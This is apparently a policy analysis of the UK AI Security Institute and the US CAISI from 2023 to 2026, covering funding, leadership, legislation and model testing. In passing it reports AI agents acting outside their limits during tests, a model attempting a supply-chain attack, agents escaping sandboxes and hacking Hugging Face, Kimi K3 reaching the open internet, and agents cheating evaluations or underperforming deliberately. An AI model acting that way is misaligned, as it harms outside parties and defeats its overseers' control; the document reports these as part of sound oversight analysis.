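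### Spring 2026 as a test of readiness

The release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 gave governments a chance to use the capacity they had built. IFP judged the US government "largely unprepared", citing its improvised response in the first days and the fact that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still lacked access to Mythos weeks later.

Officials then argued over who should do the testing. The Washington Post, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large testing center under the Director of National Intelligence and that Commerce Department officials opposed it, in a dispute one person called a "knife fight". In May the government removed the announcement of CAISI's new agreements with developers from its website. A Post reporter attributed the removal to sensitivities within the cyber director's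 office.

CAISI had more to offer than the confusion suggests. By May 1 it had GPT-5.5's scores on nine benchmarks. The announcement of its agreements does not name the unreleased models it had tested, so it does not show what CAISI could tell officials about Mythos in the first days. IFP says the government had too few experts to brief policymakers often, and that the briefings tended to be general and sanitised.

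David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, disagreed that the episode called for a new testing apparatus. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had acted responsibly, and that the intelligence agencies were using a crisis to build permanent new infrastructure. The companies had held back general access to their strongest hacking models. No matching wave of attacks had come by September, which also fits the view that the unpreparedness did little damage. Mowshowitz replied that governments cannot count on private companies always to act responsibly. One good outcome cannot settle that dispute, because it depended on decisions the government did not control.

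UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement on April 7, because it already had access to the model and a simulated network to test it on. But the institute had not predicted the jump in capability. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks would become almost three times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

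Mowshowitz argues that Mythos surprised the United States in large part because CAISI had so little money. But Britain's much better funded institute was also surprised, which counts against this explanation. More funding seems to help an institute measure existing models faster and more reliably, but to give it only limited ability to forecast the next one. Germany, which had no such institute, moved to create one after the release and asked for access to Mythos.

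"Largely unprepared" therefore fairly describes the American response, but it is less fair to the testers. IFP was also arguing for a bigger CAISI budget, which could have paid for fuller briefings but could not have settled which department was in charge.

### Which benefits depend on high risk

The findings differ in how much danger a person must expect from AI to value them.

| What testing supplied | Is it useful if severe AI risk is low? | Public evidence that somebody acted |
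|---|---|---|
| Repairs to ChatGPT Agent and to UK AISI's own platform | Yes | OpenAI and UK AISI fixed the faults |
| Hijacking rates, abilities and costs of Chinese models | Yes, for buyers and trade officials | A senator cited the results, but nobody has shown a changed decision |
| Results from simulated company networks | Yes, if AI makes ordinary hacking worse | The NCSC issued new advice, and its effect is unknown |
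| The lag of open-weight models | Partly, as a guide to cheaper products | The estimate reinforced existing advice |
| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Little | Companies improved them, but the testers' share of the credit is unclear |
| Help that models give novices in biology | Partly, as evidence that AI can speed up science | No named decision |
| Tests for self-replication and deliberate underperformance | Little, except as reassurance | No named decision |

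The public record may understate how much governments have used the results. Agencies have good reason to hide a decision about a weapon or a weakness in a bank, and the British government says that UK AISI's findings reach its national security partners. But secrecy also lets an agency claim influence that outsiders can't check. If agencies named a few of these decisions after the danger had passed, outsiders could better judge whether the less visible work is worth its cost.

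Testing can also do harm. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. It later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on), and it tightened the security of its tests. People who think AI risk is low expect smaller benefits from testing, and they have to weigh such accidents against those benefits. People who fear loss of control may regard the accident as one of the institute's most important findings.

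## What has happened to the UK AI Security Institute since 2023?

Since 2023, UK AISI has served three prime ministers from two parties, and the department that first housed it no longer exists. It has kept its main job of testing frontier models and has never had legal power over the companies that make them.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, like the one behind ChatGPT. The taskforce's original purpose was wider than testing. Ministers wanted it to help Britain build and use such models safely, and they compared it with the taskforce that had bought the country's Covid vaccines. Under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, it became mainly a team of safety researchers, and in September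 ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Two months later Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's permanent successor, housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, DSIT's founding paper for the institute, presents AI in its introduction as a way to raise growth, boost health, improve public services and increase security. So the government justified the institute partly on economic grounds from the start.

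Leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement had no legal force. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for these tests. They asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

### "Safety" becomes "Security"

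Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Ministers told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary business. They said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. They added that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

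The claim that these had always been the priorities is only partly right. Sunak's government launched the institute with a promise to examine the whole range of risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Work on loss of control continued after 2025, including tests for self-replication. So did some research on society, including studies of chatbot persuasion and of people who use AI for emotional support. Bias is the clearest loss. The government said other programmes covered it, citing a competition that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, but such a competition does not give officials the ability to test frontier models for bias.

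Ministers may also have had a diplomatic motive. Days before the change, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the new Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety. The government did not give this as a reason, so the motive is inferred from the timing.

Whatever the motive, the new description made the institute easier to support for people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, because fraud and cyberattacks already happen. It also made the institute harder to support for people who worry most about discrimination.

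### A budget that fell before it rose

In April 2025, DSIT set the institute's budget for 2025/26 at £66 million (DSIT, 2025). That June's Spending Review, which fixed departments' budgets for several years ahead, allocated the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's plan to spread AI through the economy, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

The £240 million was a cut, though it sounded like an increase, because it had to last four years. In plans published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which was £6 million (9 percent) a year less in cash than before. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real-terms cut of 16 percent.

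DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant to "maintain current operations". The department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. Of the nine programmes in its table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to European Union research schemes were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT described all these figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money between years and programmes.

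The government dropped its plan to hold the institute steady after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself acted outside their limits during tests in the summer of 2026. On 23 October it promised a further £120 million for the institute in that month's Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the total but not the period it covers. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. Spread over all four years of the Spending Review, it would raise the budget to £90 million a year. Either would more than reverse the cut, but if the institute had to spend all the money in one year, its budget would then drop back to £60 million.

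The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. Before that, the government had committed £115 million from its defence plan to AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). The Prime Minister's Office put the Budget's total at £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If that total includes the institute's £120 million, the institute receives about a quarter of it and the rest goes mainly to defences.

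### Three directors and a new home

In autumn 2025, Adam Beaumont took over as interim director from the institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, who was serving as DSIT's interim director general for AI. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the choice as a sign that national security would remain the institute's focus. Beaumont explained the job in terms close to the no-regret argument. He said nobody knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that the government needed evidence to act "with proportion and confidence".

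In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had most recently worked with DSIT, joined as chief strategy officer. By the end of November the institute called both men its directors on its page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

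The institute has had three directors in about three years, one of them interim, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has left. Jade Leung provides some continuity. She was chief technology officer when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made her his AI adviser in August 2025, and she moved up to vice-chair under his successor in September 2026.

That successor, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within a week. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes how Burnham divided its work. The institute moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, along with a task force to support him on AI. The business department took charge of the adoption of AI and of emerging technologies. A government team that builds AI tools for public services went to the culture department. Burnham also promoted Narayan to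 attend Cabinet, but Ball found it unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day.

The reorganisation caused delays, as such changes usually do. One consultant told James Ball that he did not expect to get work done before September or October. In *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, Koopman (2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the former department still had nowhere to go. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

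The move helped the institute by putting its staff in the prime minister's own department, but responsibility for acting on its findings became more spread out. De Zoete gave evidence beside the Cabinet Office's most senior official and a director general from the business department at the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) hearing on 13 October. If the institute finds that a model could help someone attack a hospital, it can reach the prime minister quickly, but several departments may then have to agree on what to do.

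### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute used its new position four months later, on 29 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter. The government published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). After Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham about AI companies that use AI to improve AI, Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

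In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second passage, their conclusion, they warned that capabilities could outrun human control. They limited the warning to what could happen "on the current course" and gave no probability or date in either passage.

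Burnham put it more strongly than the directors, who had described a possible danger and twice stressed their uncertainty about it. He told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months", and a government press release that day warned of a tipping point. A prime minister can reasonably act on a possible danger, but someone who knew only the press release would think the institute was surer than it was.

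As further evidence, Burnham told the committee that some people in the AI companies were becoming worried themselves, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The welfare department had just suffered an attack that he suspected AI tools had made possible.

Burnham offered four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to conclude as the "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. And AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it.

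He also gave the institute more to do. It will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. Writing standards for other governments to adopt is diplomatic as well as technical work, and it will be another demand on the time of people who test models.

### Why it survived

Burnham cancelled Starmer's plan for a digital identity system in the same week that he scrapped DSIT, so the institute did not survive merely out of habit. No minister has explained at length why the government kept it, but its history suggests several reasons.

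Each government could use the institute for its own purposes. It supported Sunak's wish to lead the international debate on AI safety. Starmer's government funded it through a plan for economic growth and described its work as security. Burnham needed expert help for the G20, and he told the Liaison Committee that Sunak deserved credit for creating "a global asset". De Zoete helped found the institute under a Conservative government and now runs it under a Labour one.

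Few people had a reason to attack the institute. It accounted for only about 0.4 percent of DSIT's planned research spending, and it gave companies skilled outside testing without the power to fine them or delay their products. Britain gained early knowledge of models built mostly by foreign companies. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) described the institute as keeping the country in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents.

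The incidents in the summer of 2026 made closing the institute even less attractive, but they came too late to explain why Labour kept it in 2024. Its lack of legal powers probably mattered more to its survival. Plans to give it a new legal status, or to place binding duties on companies, have made much less progress than the institute itself.

### The case for legal powers

People often confuse a statutory footing for the institute with statutory powers, though Parliament could grant either without the other. A statutory footing would mean that an Act of Parliament establishes the institute, so ministers could not close it or merge it with another body without a new law. Statutory powers would let the institute, or a regulator, require companies to provide things such as a model to test.

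Before the institute changed its name, Starmer's government was drafting an AI bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which has some independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* attributes these details to media reports. The plan never became law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, Narayan (2026) gave the government's position as of April 2026, which was that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems where people use them, and that the institute's role was to gather evidence about risks.

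In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action on other harms, including discrimination and invasions of privacy. It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that no single body coordinates their work.

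*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, made the most detailed case for legislation. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several concern things the institute cannot do, or can do only with a company's permission.

| Question | Position now | What the committee finds missing |
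|---|---|---|
| Can the institute test a model before release? | Only if the developer agrees | A legal power of access |
| Must a developer disclose an incident? | Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it | Compulsory reporting |
| Can the government control risky models that a company uses only internally? | It relies on the company's cooperation | Controls on internal use, training and containment |
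| What happens if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees? | Nothing guarantees that the company will act | A power to restrict or halt the model's use |

The case for a legal right of access is weaker than it was in 2024, because voluntary access has worked better than MPs feared then, at least with some companies. The institute has since tested several of the strongest American models early, including Claude Mythos Preview. But a company can end voluntary access at any time, and would have most reason to do so when it expected a bad result.

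The gap over internal use matters more after the November letter, because a test shortly before public release can miss dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally. The institute can ask to see models in internal use, but Parliament has given nobody the power to require access.

Better access would not resolve disagreements over test results. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision. On that view, the institute could keep testing without becoming a regulator, while ministers or another body held the power to stop a release. Its staff would also not have to punish companies whose engineers they work with every day.

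### The case against, and where legislation stands

Ministers' main objection concerns Britain's position in the world. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

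The business committee accepts part of this, noting that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. It proposes combining domestic law with an international convention because it thinks neither is enough alone. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law would reach at least one leading developer directly.

The strength of Reynolds's warning depends on what the law would require. If Britain claimed the right to block a model for months, a company might well launch elsewhere first. A duty to report serious incidents would be a much smaller burden, and few companies would give up a large market to avoid it. A duty to provide models for testing falls between the two. It would change little for a company that already cooperates, but it could provoke one that does not.

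Another objection is that legal powers could damage the institute's useful relationship with companies, which may be more open with researchers than with officials who could use the information against them. In the United States, one developer's lawyers reportedly warned that cooperation can also bring liability. Giving enforcement to a separate regulator would reduce the problem, but would not remove it if the institute had to pass on what it learned.

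Narayan said in his September statement that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". For ministers, this is a reason to improve guidance before writing new law. A supporter of legislation would answer that the companies could have followed good practice voluntarily and did not. Both arguments also apply to the institute, because its own testing went wrong too. If the law imposed safety duties on anyone who runs powerful AI agents, it would have to cover the institute, and another body would have to enforce it.

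At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan also argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners.

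Copyright also offers little protection against models built abroad. Breese describes how the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the training after accepting that there was no evidence it had happened in Britain. A rule about training in Britain would not make a foreign model any safer for people in Britain who use it.

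In early December 2026 Britain had no law on frontier AI safety, and the government had not introduced a bill to create one. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is about defending networks, and would make operators of essential services, data centres and IT suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan (2026) told the business committee in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Since then Burnham has asked companies to report incidents and accept independent checks, two of the measures the committee wants the law to require, while Reynolds has argued against relying on a national law.

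Reynolds's objections do not apply to putting the institute on a statutory footing. An Act that only established the institute would place no duties on companies, so it would give them no reason to withhold models. It would also prevent a prime minister from closing the institute as quickly as Burnham closed DSIT. However, the institute might lose some influence, since an arm's-length body would probably have less direct contact with the prime minister than the institute has now.

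## What has happened to the US center since 2023?

CAISI opened in the same month as the British institute and has done much of the same technical work, but it has been less stable. It has had three names, and three people led it between April and July 2026. Many of the changes affected only its staff or vocabulary. The biggest change to its job came in June 2026, when President Trump put other agencies in charge of judging how well frontier models can hack.

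| Date | What happened | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked the order behind the institute's founding | The mandate |
| Early 2025 | The first director and other staff left | The people |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute became CAISI | The name, and part of the mandate |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan gave CAISI new tasks | The mandate |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns left within days and Chris Fall replaced him | The people |
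| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 gave the testing of hacking ability to other agencies | The mandate |
| June 2026 | Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports | The mandate, in practice |
| July 2026 | Fall resigned and NIST's director took over as acting head | The people |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI became CAISSI | The name only |
| Autumn 2026 | The White House asked staff to report to it informally | The chain of command, but not on paper |

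### Founded by one president and kept by another

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023, and in November the Commerce Department opened the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not license or fine companies, so the institute depended on companies agreeing to cooperate. ABC News reported that leading developers promised to share details about their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. Anthropic and OpenAI reached testing agreements with it in 2024.

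Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. This ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, the main compulsory part of the system. The institute remained because the Commerce Department could keep it open on its own authority, but Trump had cancelled the instructions its staff were carrying out.

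For the next few months the institute's main problem was keeping its staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. This was a serious threat to the institute, which was little more than a year old, because recent hires are usually on probation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes "significant changes" at the start of Trump's term and an expectation that the institute would shift from safety to speeding up AI.

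The technical work continued. That same February, the institute signed the agreement with Scale AI that led to the DualChem chemistry questions. It had published its first experiments on hijacking AI agents in January, and that research led to its September 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than those built on American models. The institute could hardly have done this work if it had lost most of its testers.

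### What Lutnick dropped and what he added

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. In a statement quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while making sure that commercial AI systems stayed secure.

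Lutnick renounced censorship and regulation, but the institute had never had the power to do either, and its standards were voluntary. More important, he gave it the job of promoting the AI industry, and an agency that promotes an industry has a reason to go easy on the products it tests. CAISI's published work does not show that this happened, and its 2026 finding that a DeepSeek model was often cheaper than its American equivalent was unwelcome to anyone selling American AI. But nearly all of CAISI's detailed public reports since the renaming have been about Chinese models, so outsiders have had little chance to see how it judges American ones.

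Some supporters of testing welcomed the announcement. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, praised "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and called for more resources and authority (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson had a tactical reason to emphasize continuity, but his description was largely right because the center stayed inside NIST, kept its agreements with companies and went on testing for hacking, biological and chemical risks.

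The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations, and more than 25 of them name NIST. Slides that NIST prepared for its advisers in March 2026 list the tasks, which include the following:

- Build evaluations of risks to national security and keep them up to date.
- Study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of whether they repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censorship.
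- Publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves.
- Work with defence and intelligence agencies on security standards for AI data centres.

Under the same plan, NIST had to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. But the administration also asked for an examination of political content in Chinese models. CAISI carried it out and found, in one of its reports on DeepSeek, that the company's models advanced the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

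By March 2026, CAISI listed its focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The word "safety" appears in none of them. The list is a poor guide to CAISI's work, much of which would have suited the old institute.

For example, the staff had built an automated system to attack AI agents. It tries many attacks on a model, keeps the most effective, varies them and tries again, in a process modelled on natural selection. It also measures how much effort a successful attack takes. Ordinary security tests use a fixed list of attacks, while real attackers adapt, so these tests often make a model look more secure than it is. CAISI had also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, drafted guidelines for automated testing,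 and received about 400 responses to a public request for advice on securing agents.

The renaming and the Action Plan changed the center's mandate by adding commercial and diplomatic purposes that fit awkwardly with independent testing. But the testing of dangerous abilities, which matters most to people who worry about severe risk, lost little in 2025.

### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the center, but replaced him within a week. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

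The accounts differ on whether Burns ever started work and on who removed him. A Commerce official told Mitchell, without giving a reason, that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", and her sources said Burns was still in the process of joining. The Washington Post's anonymous sources said that he began work on Monday, April 20, and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. According to Slashdot's summary of the Post's report, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), officials objected to his time at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he was getting the job.

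The two versions conflict less than they seem to, since a new employee is usually still completing the formalities in his first week. The Post's account also explains the timing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the AI Action Plan, also thought it obvious that Burns had lost the job because of Anthropic. He called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal", and noted that Burns had relocated and given up his Anthropic shares for the job. Ball's opinion is informed, but he had left the government by then, so it is not direct evidence.

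Officials still wanted Anthropic's products despite the dispute over the company. When the administration removed from its testing center someone who knew how Anthropic worked, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model. Only about 40 organisations had access to the model, whose hacking ability had alarmed the government that month.

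Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. On May 5 he announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force, but the center had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. Less than a week later, the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website without explanation, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal did not change the center's staff or mandate, but it suggested that the center no longer fully controlled what it told the public.

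Lutnick, the secretary responsible for the center, had by then invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official described the invitation to The Information, and Reuters dates it to about April. The change in CAISI's chain of command therefore started months before the press reported it.

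### Executive Order 14409

The new order came out of a period when other senior people were also changing roles. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two technology investors, had shaped the administration's AI policy, but Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how influence passed to a wider group of officials as a result.

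Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office to watch. He cancelled after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, saying he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Sacks had dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. On June 2, Trump signed an order that kept the draft's main provisions except the longer review.

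Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary 30-day review. A model that passes the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether an unfinished model is covered and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it after the government does.

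The director of the NSA decides on covered models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and defence officials. The Commerce Department can advise on the system's design through the director of NIST, but the order does not list it among those the NSA consults on decisions. The order does not mention CAISI. A month earlier, NIST had repeated that CAISI was the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

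The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order does not address biological or chemical weapons, loss of control, or Chinese models. CAISI therefore kept most of its subjects but lost the lead on hacking, the most urgent one in 2026. But Reuters reported in October that CAISI still had a role in the framework for testing models before release.

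The argument for the change is sensible, because the NSA has some of the best hackers in government, knows which weaknesses foreign spies exploit, and can run secret tests on its own secure systems. But some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Bernie Sanders said a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and doubted that the framework would be voluntary in practice.

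The order may have increased the technical capacity of the government as a whole, because it required agencies with more money and expertise to take part. But people who think severe AI risk is unlikely gain mainly from results that a company, a hospital or a federal buyer can read, such as how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. A secret NSA benchmark doesn't directly help them, and it serves a narrower purpose than CAISI did.

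The government soon considered a programme called Gold Eagle, under which it would decide which partners could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz (2026). This would go further than the June order, which only allows developers to choose those partners together with the government.

### The halt to publication

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report. The Journal called the order a victory for him and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House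 spokeswoman did not address the instruction and told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Senator Budd sent his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He did not object to the NSA's new role and called its expertise critical. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and that leading AI companies trust NIST's staff. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording allows that reading but more naturally refers to decisions about which models are covered, and CAISI does not make the decision under either reading.

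The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on the Chinese company's open-weight model, is dated July 8, twelve days after Budd's letter. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It found the model similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, six months older, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, four months older. UK AISI separately put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks. Outsiders can see this agreement only because both institutes published their results.

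Later in July the two institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, so defenders had some information about its cyber capabilities before anyone could download the model.

Both reports were about Chinese models. Officials may have paused only reports on American models, or they may have relaxed the instruction for a few weeks, perhaps because of Budd's letter. Public evidence doesn't show which happened. By November, ABC News was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but it didn't mention the July reports.

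Even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models had become narrower. On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick citing reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the Action Plan asked for them (Khanna 2026). The plan asks for publication only "as appropriate," so officials can withhold the results without breaking any instruction. The omission is still odd, because the Trump administration itself had added this task and an evaluation of propaganda doesn't help hackers.

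Secrecy is easier to justify for hacking results, especially since companies were still repairing flaws that Mythos had found. But agencies can publish a score and an estimate of the gap between models without describing an attack, as both institutes had already done.

Some of CAISI's work reached the public by other routes. Scale AI published the DualChem results in October, and another division of NIST publishes scores from its own testing platform. Neither could replace CAISI's reports on hacking, which drew on private tests and on models that few outsiders could use.

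### A director's departure and an acting head

Fall resigned as the center's permanent head on July 20, three months after he took the job. The next day, OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape and the hacking that followed, the most serious known accident of its kind.

Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House gave a reason for his departure. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall.

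In April the department announced Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership. The statement it gave Mitchell did not describe the post as temporary, so the official's explanation looks like an afterthought. But Raman joined NIST only on June 30, so if he had already spent weeks on candidates, the search probably began about when he arrived. That suggests officials planned to replace Fall before he resigned. It does not show whether they had intended to since April, or whether Fall wanted to go.

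Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of the center while continuing to run NIST. The department said it would name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". In early November, about 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the post was still empty. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, counted two leadership changes in three months.

These personnel changes also affected the work. An acting director who also runs a large agency has less time to argue with the Treasury and the NSA over who tests what, and a company negotiating access to its unreleased model will want to know who will be in charge when the tests end. Khanna made a similar argument about China, writing that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. He thought it was dangerous for the center to have no permanent director at such a time,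 but he did not show that having one would have changed what happened.

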